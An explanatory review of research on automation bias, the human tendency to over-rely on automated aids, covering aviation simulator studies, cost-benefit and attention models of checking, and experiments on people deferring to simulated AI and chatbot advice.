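# Why people over-rely on automated advice: the cognitive mechanisms proposed to explain automation bias

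## The errors to be explained

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, which leads people to adopt the aid's mistakes. An automated aid is any system that gives a person alerts, diagnoses or recommendations but leaves the decision to them, such as a cockpit warning, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis. Raw data is the evidence the person could inspect without the aid, such as the gauges, the X-ray image or the patient's record. Verification is checking the aid's output against the raw data before acting on it.

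The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier named automation bias in the 1990s, while studying automated cockpits with NASA. The aviation industry had brought in flight computers largely to reduce human error, but they suspected that the computers were also introducing new errors. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count the case among the harms of automation bias, because the operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

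Skitka and Mosier sort the errors into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. For example, a driver reverses into a low post visible in the mirror because the parking sensor did not beep. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when a driver follows a navigation app's instruction to turn into a one-way street, past a sign that forbids the turn.

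*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the bias as the omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so this definition includes an explanation of the errors. But a person who reads every gauge, trusts the computer over their own judgement and follows its wrong advice has made a commission error without replacing information seeking. It is clearer to treat the errors as what needs explaining and the shortcut as one possible explanation.

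Jovchevski and colleagues add that the person must have had access to the contradicting evidence. On their account, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake without showing bias. They also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check.

### The same events with and without an aid

People miss things without computers too, so an omission error proves little about automation unless we know how often unaided people would have missed the same event. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, of NASA's Ames Research Center, published that comparison in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme.

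Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds on a desktop computer. The screen had four quadrants. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target circle lined up with the aircraft symbol. This task never paused and needed the most constant attention. In another, the aircraft moved across a map, and the student pressed a button at each red or blue waypoint. A third quadrant held four gauges. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If the student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal by itself.

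For half the students, the fourth quadrant displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do about them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were always accurate. The remaining students had the same tasks and no aid.

Each student faced 100 events over the eight flights. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on the other six. Skitka counted an omission error only when a student did nothing; any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event.

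| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the six events the aid left unannounced | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

So students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3% of the same events. Workload cannot explain the gap, because the unaided group had the same joystick, map and gauges to attend to. (Skitka's own discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these six events at 65%, which does not fit an average of 2.44 misses. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published paper, gives 41% missed and about 65% as the share of wrong directives that students followed, so the 65% in the NASA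 report is probably the commission figure in the wrong place.)

Commission errors were even more frequent, and they varied considerably between students. One student followed none of the six wrong directives, and nearly half followed five or six. Skitka presents these numbers only as a base rate, since nobody can follow a wrong directive without an aid and so there is no unaided group to compare. Still, the gauge or map that contradicted each directive was on the same screen, and every student in the aided group correctly recalled afterwards that those instruments were accurate.

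The aid did help overall. It was right on 88% of events and the students who had it scored 88.67%, which Skitka reads as people performing at almost exactly the level of the automation. The match is partly a coincidence. A student who followed the aid blindly would have scored 88 by getting only the correctly announced events right. The actual students missed about five of those events but got between five and six of the other twelve right. Compared with the unaided group, they gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right, lost a little over two where it gave no message and lost almost four where it was wrong, for a net gain of five. Whether an imperfect aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. Failures did little harm in a simulator that counted 100 events equally, but shutting down an engine by mistake could be much more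 serious.

The students who relied so heavily on the aid underestimated its accuracy on average. It announced 94% of events and gave correct directives 94% of the time, but their average estimates were 81.35% and 81.89%. Three of the 40 described it as 100% reliable, but when Skitka asked for figures, even they estimated that it had sometimes failed. The students also knew that the gauges were always right, yet they followed the aid against the gauges about two times in three. Any explanation that starts from an inflated opinion of the machine has to account for this result.

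Explanations based on saving effort also face a problem here, though a smaller one. If the aid took over part of the monitoring, participants should have had more attention left for the joystick. But tracking performance did not differ reliably between the groups, and both groups rated the session equally difficult and reported equal effort. The aid may still have freed some attention that participants used for something the experimenters did not measure.

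After the flights, the aided students filled in a questionnaire, and Skitka correlated their answers with their errors. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) Students who agreed more strongly that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the waypoints and gauges tended to make more errors, with correlations of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. For the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate, the correlations were .44 and .59. Students who found the task easier also followed more wrong directives.

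Skitka's text and table give opposite accounts of how the aid's perceived reliability related to errors. The students estimated how often the aid had failed. In the table, higher estimates of missed events went with fewer errors of both kinds (−.32 for omissions, −.28 for commissions), and so did higher estimates of wrong directives (−.35 and −.44). Skitka writes the reverse, that the students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to err, and calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". Unless she reversed the scale without mentioning it, the signs in the table are the better guide, and the results are consistent, because students who thought the aid less reliable relied on it less.

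Even so, these are correlations among 39 people who answered after the fact, and the cause could run either way. Students who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's failures than those who didn't, and so would have given higher estimates of how often it failed. Likewise, students who agreed that they had off-loaded responsibility may have been describing what they did in the simulator, not a feeling that led to it.

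Pilots make the same kinds of error as undergraduates earning course credit, who alone would be a weak basis for conclusions about professionals. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Two-person student crews in Skitka's next experiment still made both kinds of error, so adding a second person does not eliminate them.

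### The stages of an aided decision

In one wrong directive from the 1999 experiment, the aid displays a message that a gauge has gone into the red, although the gauge's pointer, in another corner of the screen, is in its normal range. The student first either looks at the gauge or does not. Which raw data people look at, and how much of it, is called their information sampling. A student who looks must still register the pointer's position, weigh it against the message, and then press the button or leave it alone.

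The proposed causes act at different points along this path:

- Saving mental effort acts mainly at the looking stage: people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little thought on a judgement as they can get away with, and checking a gauge costs some.
- Reduced attention to the raw data acts there too, when other tasks compete for the eyes and a run of correct messages has made checking feel unnecessary.
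- Marks that an aid places on a screen or image change where the person looks, drawing the eye to the marked spot and away from everything else.
- Diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less answerable for an outcome when another agent shares the task, weakens the motive to look at all.
- Inattentive processing spoils the taking-in: the eyes land on the gauge while the mind is on the joystick, and the position of the pointer does not register.
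- Belief that machines judge better than people acts at the weighing, where it leads the person to register the contrary evidence and give it too little weight, an error known as discounting.
- Anchoring acts at the weighing as well, because a person who has seen the aid's answer first tends to end up too close to it.
- Heuristic substitution bypasses the middle of the path, as the person answers "what does the aid say?" in place of "what does the evidence show?" and goes straight from message to button.

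Several of these mechanisms could act at more than one point. Someone convinced that computers rarely err has a reason to discount the gauge and an equally good reason never to look at it. Diffusion of responsibility might lead a person to skip the check, or to follow the message more readily if the check leaves them in doubt.

Omission errors arise slightly differently because the automation gives no message. The student has to check the gauges unprompted, and no recommendation contradicts a pointer in the red. Discounting can explain a missed event only if the student saw the pointer in the red zone and took the lack of an alert as a sign that all was well. That is possible, but most omissions seem more likely to happen because the student didn't look. Commission errors could arise at any stage.

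The 1999 experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it recorded button presses and joystick movements, and a student who never looked at the gauge pressed the same button as one who read it correctly and disregarded it. Skitka recognised the problem and later used written scenarios that showed people the contrary evidence directly.

The main distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw is between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid, or its lack of an alert, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In the strong form, the person does so despite being aware of that evidence. The paper regards the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as undue deference to the machine. The distinction helps sort explanations, since those based on effort and attention mostly predict the weak form, while those based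 on a belief that machines are superior most directly predict the strong one. It does not clearly cover someone who looks at a gauge without taking in its reading, because that person has consulted the evidence but is not aware of it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, an older term in automation research that overlaps with automation bias, means monitoring or checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. It describes how a person monitors the system, while omission and commission errors are mistakes the person makes, and either can occur without the other. An operator who stops checking a system that works perfectly is complacent but makes no error. A radiologist who studies the whole image, sees nothing wrong and still defers to the program's warning has made a commission error with no lapse in checking.

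Complacency and automation bias overlap when a person checks too little and the aid then fails. This is the weak form of the bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues say resembles complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and they propose a single attention-based model of both. In their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias errors do not seem to require that competition. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting computer-analysed heart traces.

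Skitka concluded from her experiment that automation bias is not the result of "a general tendency toward complacency". She was using "complacency" more loosely, to mean a slackness that people would show with or without an aid, and the unaided group's 3% miss rate does rule that out. But students with an aid missed 41% of six events that the unaided group almost always caught, so one would still suspect complacency toward the aid itself. To show complacency in the strict sense, the experimenters would have needed a standard for how often a student should check the gauges and a record of how often each one did, and they had neither.

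## Saving mental effort

Checking an automated aid takes effort, which a person can save by accepting its message. Skitka and colleagues concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information", as quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine. The effort account has two versions, which differ on whether the person ever chooses not to check.

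### Accepting by default

In the default version, the person follows the message because that is the easy response and nothing interrupts it, without ever deciding to skip the check. Psychologists usually describe this with dual-process theory, the view that judgement combines fast intuition with slower, effortful deliberation, which may or may not check the intuition. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a form of the theory in which fast processes produce a default answer that stands unless deliberation steps in. People are cognitive misers in the sense that deliberation often doesn't step in.

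A well-known puzzle shows the pattern. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball must cost 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds of arithmetic, but many people never do it because 10 cents feels right.

When people use an automated aid, the aid supplies the default response. A student in Skitka's simulator who reads that a gauge is in the red presses the button unless something, perhaps a glimpse of the pointer, prompts deliberation. The theory is weak on what prompts it. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the leading accounts of the switch from intuition to deliberation fail because they assume that some answers can come only from deliberation. On that assumption, someone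 who has read only the message has no rival answer in mind, so they notice no conflict and have no reason to start checking. Yet one of Skitka's students followed none of the six wrong directives, so some people evidently do start checking.

### Choosing whether to check

In the choice version, people check when it seems worth the trouble. Borrowing from behavioural economics, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh, without necessarily being aware of it, the effort of checking against what they could gain by it. A simple form of the rule is to check the aid if:

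P(aid wrong) × P(check catches it) × cost of the error > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a person loses 10 points by following a wrong recommendation, a check takes time and effort worth 1 point, and a check catches 90% of the aid's mistakes.

| | Aid is right 95% of the time | Aid is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss a check prevents | 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 |
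| Cost of the check | 1 | 1 |
| Better policy | Skip the check | Check |
| Wrong recommendations followed per 100 decisions under that policy | 5 | 2 |
| Total cost per decision under that policy | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Checking is no longer worth the effort once the aid is right more than about 89% of the time. With these numbers, the better aid leads to more errors. Someone who sensibly leaves the 95% aid unchecked follows five wrong recommendations in every hundred decisions, while someone who sensibly checks the 80% aid follows two. The person with the better aid is still better off, because checking every time would take more effort than preventing those errors is worth. So a commission error does not by itself show poor reasoning. The rule also provides a standard for judging complacency, by which a person is complacent if they skip checks that would have been worth the effort.

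In the rule, effort and errors count only as much as they matter to the person deciding whether to check. Shutting down a healthy engine could have serious consequences for a pilot, whereas missing a gauge reading had almost none for Skitka's undergraduates, so skipping the check was perhaps a reasonable choice for them. But the gauge was on the same screen as the message, so checking it took only a glance, and the effort they saved did not improve their tracking. Nobody measured how much effort a glance took or how much the students minded an error, so the rule could fit almost anything they did. It can be tested only when an experimenter changes one of its terms and sees whether checking changes in the predicted direction.

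The choice version also faces a logical objection, since people who deliberate about whether deliberating is worthwhile have already used some of the effort they hoped to save. They may instead learn from experience how often a certain kind of check finds a problem, and act on that expectation without working it out each time. The choice version is then hardly more conscious than the default version, and the two differ mainly in emphasis. The choice version predicts that checking will depend on the aid's reliability, the stakes and the effort a check takes, while the default version predicts that people will follow the aid more when something weakens deliberation, such as tiredness or haste.

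In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of people's reliance on chatbots, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They also suggest that people may accept the AI's answer without checking it when a task demands more than they have the time or capacity to process.

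In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera drew attention to verification complexity, the work needed to establish whether an aid is right, which varies widely between tasks. Checking a gauge takes one look, but checking a program's verdict on a scan may mean reading the whole scan. That effort could explain why automation bias occurs in radiology even when the radiologist has no other task.

The effort account fits less well with a study of computer-aided prescribing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants made both omission and commission errors when using software that warned of prescribing mistakes, but that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors. Under an effort account, both should matter. One possible reply is that a more complex prescribing task does not necessarily make any particular warning harder to check.

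### What pilots noticed while planning a route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied what happens when a computer does the first part of the work. They gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a program that displayed weather maps and calculated the time and fuel for any route. Ten pilots had to sketch every new route themselves, point by point. Another ten could also ask the program for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The program proposed a route to the remaining ten as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

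In one scenario, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went around it to the north. Six of the ten who sketched compared at least two specific routes in detail, but only one pilot in each of the other two groups did. The program's route passed close to the forecast edge of the storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose it. Only two of the sketchers chose it, and six stayed farther north. Their comments as they worked suggest they were allowing for the forecast being wrong.

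Pilots in the three groups were about equally likely to look at the radar, the weather fronts and the winds, so the suggestion did not stop them from looking at the raw data. Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pilots had to work. Pilots who drew the route leg by leg had to choose at one point between turning towards the destination and continuing past the storm. They zoomed in to decide, and the enlarged map showed how close the shorter leg came to the storm. Pilots who received a finished route tended to view it on the national map, where it looked fine. The researchers therefore consider "overreliance" a shallow label for what happened.

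The sketchers noticed the risk of bad weather because they were doing the planning, and when the program took over the planning, people lost that chance to notice it. An aid could therefore reduce checking even among people who are willing to check. This explanation differs from both versions of the effort account, because the sketchers neither decided to check for bad weather nor overrode a default by deliberating.

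But pilots who did the work themselves did not always produce a better plan. In the next scenario, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm and into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 took the more efficient northern route. The first scenario shows that suggestions reduce exploration, which could let an error through if the suggestion were bad. It does not show automation bias itself, because Layton and colleagues regard all the northern routes as reasonable.

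### Cheaper checks and higher stakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the choice version more directly. In five studies, 731 people recruited online looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time in the main studies. The mazes ranged from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

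Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Drawing the path made no reliable difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the hardest. This is roughly what the choice version predicts, because finding the exit of a small maze oneself is about as quick as checking the AI's path, so the drawing saves much less effort there than in a 50 × 50 maze. However, the researchers had expected the drawing to help on the medium mazes as well.

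The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), participants had to trace the words onto the maze themselves, and they accepted as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. Another version was much easier to check because the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Fifteen people saw this version on the hardest mazes, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that strong automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues' term for following advice one knows is wrong, was rare with this AI.

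These manipulations changed both the effort of checking and the chance that a check would catch an error, P(check catches it) in the rule. A path that visibly breaks through a wall makes a check easier and more likely to succeed. In large mazes, people may accept more wrong answers because they tried to find the exit and got lost. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish people who chose not to check from people who checked and failed.

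The fourth study avoids this problem by changing only the stakes. Its 114 participants earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. On the scale of the researchers' statistical models, the higher pay had an effect of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), considerably less than the 2.47 in the same study for the drawn path, an explanation that made mistakes easy to see. The effect of pay would be hard to explain if accepting the AI were a fixed habit.

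In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how many credits 76 people would give up to save effort. Each person chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The number of credits offered with the explanation rose or fell after each choice until it settled near the point where the person had no preference. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

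The researchers designed the task so that differences in trust would not obscure the effect of effort. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", reminded people that they could reject them, gave no accuracy figures, and gave no feedback after the training phase. This design tests whether effort matters, but not how much it matters compared with trust. Mazes are also unusual in that a correct explanation proves the answer. A program that highlights the part of an X-ray that influenced its diagnosis shows the radiologist where to look, but does not prove that the diagnosis is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that some participants enjoyed the mazes.

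They use the same framework to explain cognitive forcing, meaning designs that make people think before accepting advice. In their view, these designs work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI.

### Cognitive surrender

People can hand over the reasoning itself to a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance, and collected a small additional online sample, for a total of 1,372 participants. Participants were given seven reasoning puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. Most could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some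 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot available. Those with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

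The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, a figure that includes people who never opened it. If access made no difference to those people, the loss among those who opened it was about 27 points. So of the 80% who followed a wrong answer, roughly a third would otherwise have been right. The others would have been wrong anyway, though they may still have accepted the chatbot's answer without thinking. By the same calculation, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points among those who opened it.

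The participants had little reason to expect so many wrong answers. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half the time, far more often than an ordinary chatbot would be on short puzzles like these. In the first experiment, nobody told participants whether their answers were correct. Someone who believed the chatbot was right 95% of the time could follow the cost-benefit rule and never check the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that outperforms the user can be sensible.

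#### Time pressure

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit on each puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, so it did interfere with people's thinking. People under time pressure did not rely on the chatbot more, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to. They opened it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people without a limit, and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75%.

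In a pooled analysis of their three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender. They measured this with a ratio of people who followed a wrong answer to people who rejected it and then found the right one. Time pressure reduced the second group by about 12 points, but 8 of those points went to people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave another wrong one. Surrender rose by only about 4 points. At least in these puzzles, time pressure seems mostly to have made people worse at solving the problem, with little effect on their willingness to defer. By contrast, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was particularly pronounced under time pressure.

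#### Incentives and feedback

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they had not become more suspicious of it in general.

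This is the paper's strongest evidence that surrender responds to circumstances, but it is unclear which circumstance caused the change, because Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback. The payment gave people more to lose from an error. The feedback gave them a reason to think that the chatbot was often wrong, which raises a different term in the rule. Accuracy also rose from 42.4% to 64.2% without the chatbot, so much of the improvement may have come from thinking harder about the puzzles in general rather than from scrutinising the AI.

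Even with payment and feedback, people followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This may not count against the choice version, because the stakes were small. If the chatbot is wrong half the time and a person who thinks a question through gets it right 64% of the time, thinking it through earns only about 3 cents more on average than following the chatbot, plus a better chance in the lottery. Some people would reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort of solving a logic puzzle.

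#### Who surrenders

Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and need for cognition (a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). In the pooled analysis, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it were 4.4 times higher for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. The odds were roughly half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, and a little over a third as high for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence.

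Need for cognition is the trait most relevant to an effort account, but its effect is inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it opened the chatbot less often, but among those who opened it, the score did not reliably predict who followed a wrong answer. In the second experiment, trust in AI predicted following, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues hypothesized that need for cognition would change how much explanations helped on the hardest mazes, but found no reliable sign of it. Fluid intelligence may matter because cleverer people are better at catching errors, rather than more willing to look for them. These results suggest that beliefs about the AI matter at least as much as reluctance to think.

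The confidence ratings also fit poorly with the idea that people knowingly trade accuracy for convenience, since someone doing that should feel less sure of the result. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar pattern among professionals. Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and reported less mental burden, even on cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The burden fell whether or not the answer was right, so the experiment shows that the AI saved effort, but not that saving effort caused the mistakes.

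### Does "System 3" add anything?

Shaw and Nave present their results as support for Tri-System Theory. They argue that dual-process theories cannot describe someone accepting a machine's answer as their own, because these theories assume that all thinking happens inside the head. They add a "System 3", artificial cognition, to intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). They describe it as external, automated, data-driven and interactive, and regard it as an active participant in a person's thinking. They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task while their own reasoning stays active. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the distinction and describes surrender as the AI's output replacing the user's judgement rather than merely supporting it.

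The theory does point to a real gap in dual-process theory, which psychologists developed largely around problems where the tempting answer comes from the person's own intuition. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies out the reply may have no intuition about it, so it is strained to describe them as failing to override one.

But calling the chatbot a system does not explain why people accept its answers. Systems 1 and 2 are two ways a person processes information, whereas a chatbot is a source of information. The person reading its reply still accepts or rejects it, either quickly or after some thought. Evans and Stanovich's form of dual-process theory only needs to allow a default answer to come from outside the person's mind. It then predicts that people will adopt the chatbot's answer unless they deliberate, and that incentives to deliberate will reduce adoption. It also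 predicts more deference under time pressure, but Shaw and Nave made that prediction too, and the second experiment gave it little support.

To improve on the amended theory, Tri-System Theory would have to make a different prediction, for example that people treat a chatbot's answer differently from the same answer printed on a card. None of the three experiments makes that comparison. Shaw and Nave did offer one test. They reasoned that if people were simply using a rule of thumb based on how accurate the AI seemed, feedback exposing its errors should weaken their deference. Deference did weaken in the third experiment. This does not settle the question, because participants still accepted most wrong answers and the payment may have caused some of the change, but it gives little support to a separate system.

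The way Shaw and Nave count surrender is also a problem. When a person consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted following it as surrender (73.2% of such cases) and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining cases the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave did not record whether anyone had scrutinised the answer, so a person who thought hard and found the chatbot's justification convincing would count as having surrendered, and a person who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle would count as having offloaded the work to it. In effect they measured commission errors. Surrender may be a broader disposition than automation bias, as they say, but these data cannot show that it is.

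Chiriatti and colleagues had already made a similar proposal, to treat AI as a "System 0". *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) summarises discussions that link this idea to older theories of extended cognition, on which tools can form part of a person's thinking. "System 3" seems useful as a name for an increasingly common situation, but so far it has not explained anything about automation bias that dual-process theory, with defaults supplied from outside, does not.

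### Tired operators who checked more

Manzey and two colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology found that exhausted people skipped fewer checks of automated advice, although they should skip more if people skip checks to save effort.

Researchers trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a cabin. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it, and the student ordered a repair. To verify the diagnosis, the student had to click on the relevant readings, so the computer could record which ones they opened. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. Every student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the day session first.

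At night, the students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day. They also took longer to order a repair, 22.7 seconds compared with 19.6. Late in the second session, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 daytime students followed it, compared with one of the 16 at night. Those seven had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check that diagnosis, whereas the daytime students who caught the mistake had opened all of them.

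This result is hard to reconcile with the default version, in which tired people should deliberate less and accept more advice. The choice version also predicts less checking if tiredness makes each check take more effort, unless the benefit of checking rises as well. Manzey and colleagues suggest that it may have risen because sleep-deprived people take fewer risks, as other studies have found, or because the students used the checks to stay awake. The choice version can accommodate both explanations after the fact, but neither could have been derived from it beforehand.

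The extra checking took effort. The students rated their effort higher at night, and they were slower to click on an icon in a small side task. They seem to have protected the most important task by putting less effort into a less important one. That looks more like rationing effort than simply minimizing it.

Still, the numbers are small, and each student met only one wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had warned the students to check the aid, and the difference in readings opened was only five percentage points, from a high starting level. Besides diagnosing faults, the students only had to click the icon and log a reading every minute. Someone equally tired who was handling several demanding tasks at once might have no spare effort to shift to checking.

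## Attending less to the raw data

Checking an aid also takes attention away from other things. According to the attention account of automation bias, people with several tasks look where it seems most useful to look, and a reliable aid makes it less useful to look at whatever the aid covers. These people may be working as hard as ever. In this account, they skip checks mainly to avoid missing something elsewhere, rather than to avoid the work of checking, as the effort account proposes.

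### What makes a display worth a look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a widely used model of where people look, largely from studies of pilots' eye movements. They called it SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. One common form is:

P(look at A) = s·S − ef·Ef + ex·Ex + v·V

Here A is an area such as a gauge or a map. S is how much the area stands out, Ef is the effort of moving the eyes there, Ex is how often the person expects to find something new there, and V is how much that information matters to the task. The lower-case letters are weights. The sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so it works better as a relative share of looking than as a true probability.

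In Skitka's simulator study, students faced 100 events in about 4,000 seconds of flying, and the automated aid failed to announce six of them.

| Term | Gauges without an aid | Gauges with an aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | A pointer moves into a red zone | The same, but the aid's messages also compete for the eye |
| Effort | A glance at another part of the screen | The same |
| Expectancy | An event every 40 seconds | An unannounced event every 11 minutes |
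| Value | The cost of missing an event | The same, unless the student feels that the gauges are now the aid's job |

The events include waypoints on the map, so the expectancy figures are averages over both displays. Almost all the change is in the expectancy term, which falls about seventeenfold, while the joystick display moves constantly. SEEV therefore predicts that the students will look less at the gauges and more at the joystick display, and that this shift will probably increase as the aid's record of correct messages grows, a process related to what some researchers call learned carelessness.

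Some versions of SEEV multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, which changes the model's predictions for rare disasters. When the terms are added, the model predicts that people will still sometimes look at a gauge that could reveal an engine fire, even if it rarely changes. Multiplying them means that an expectancy near zero cancels even a very high value. The multiplied version is close to the effort account's rule for when a check is worthwhile.

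The aided students' lack of any reliable gain in tracking, already a difficulty for the effort account, is one for the attention account too.

### Watching an aid that sometimes fails

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch an aid's failures while doing other work. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, who flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

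Participants whose routine alternated in reliability caught 82% of the failures, and those whose routine stayed constant caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the system was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the participants were able to see the failures, and something about having other tasks made them miss more.

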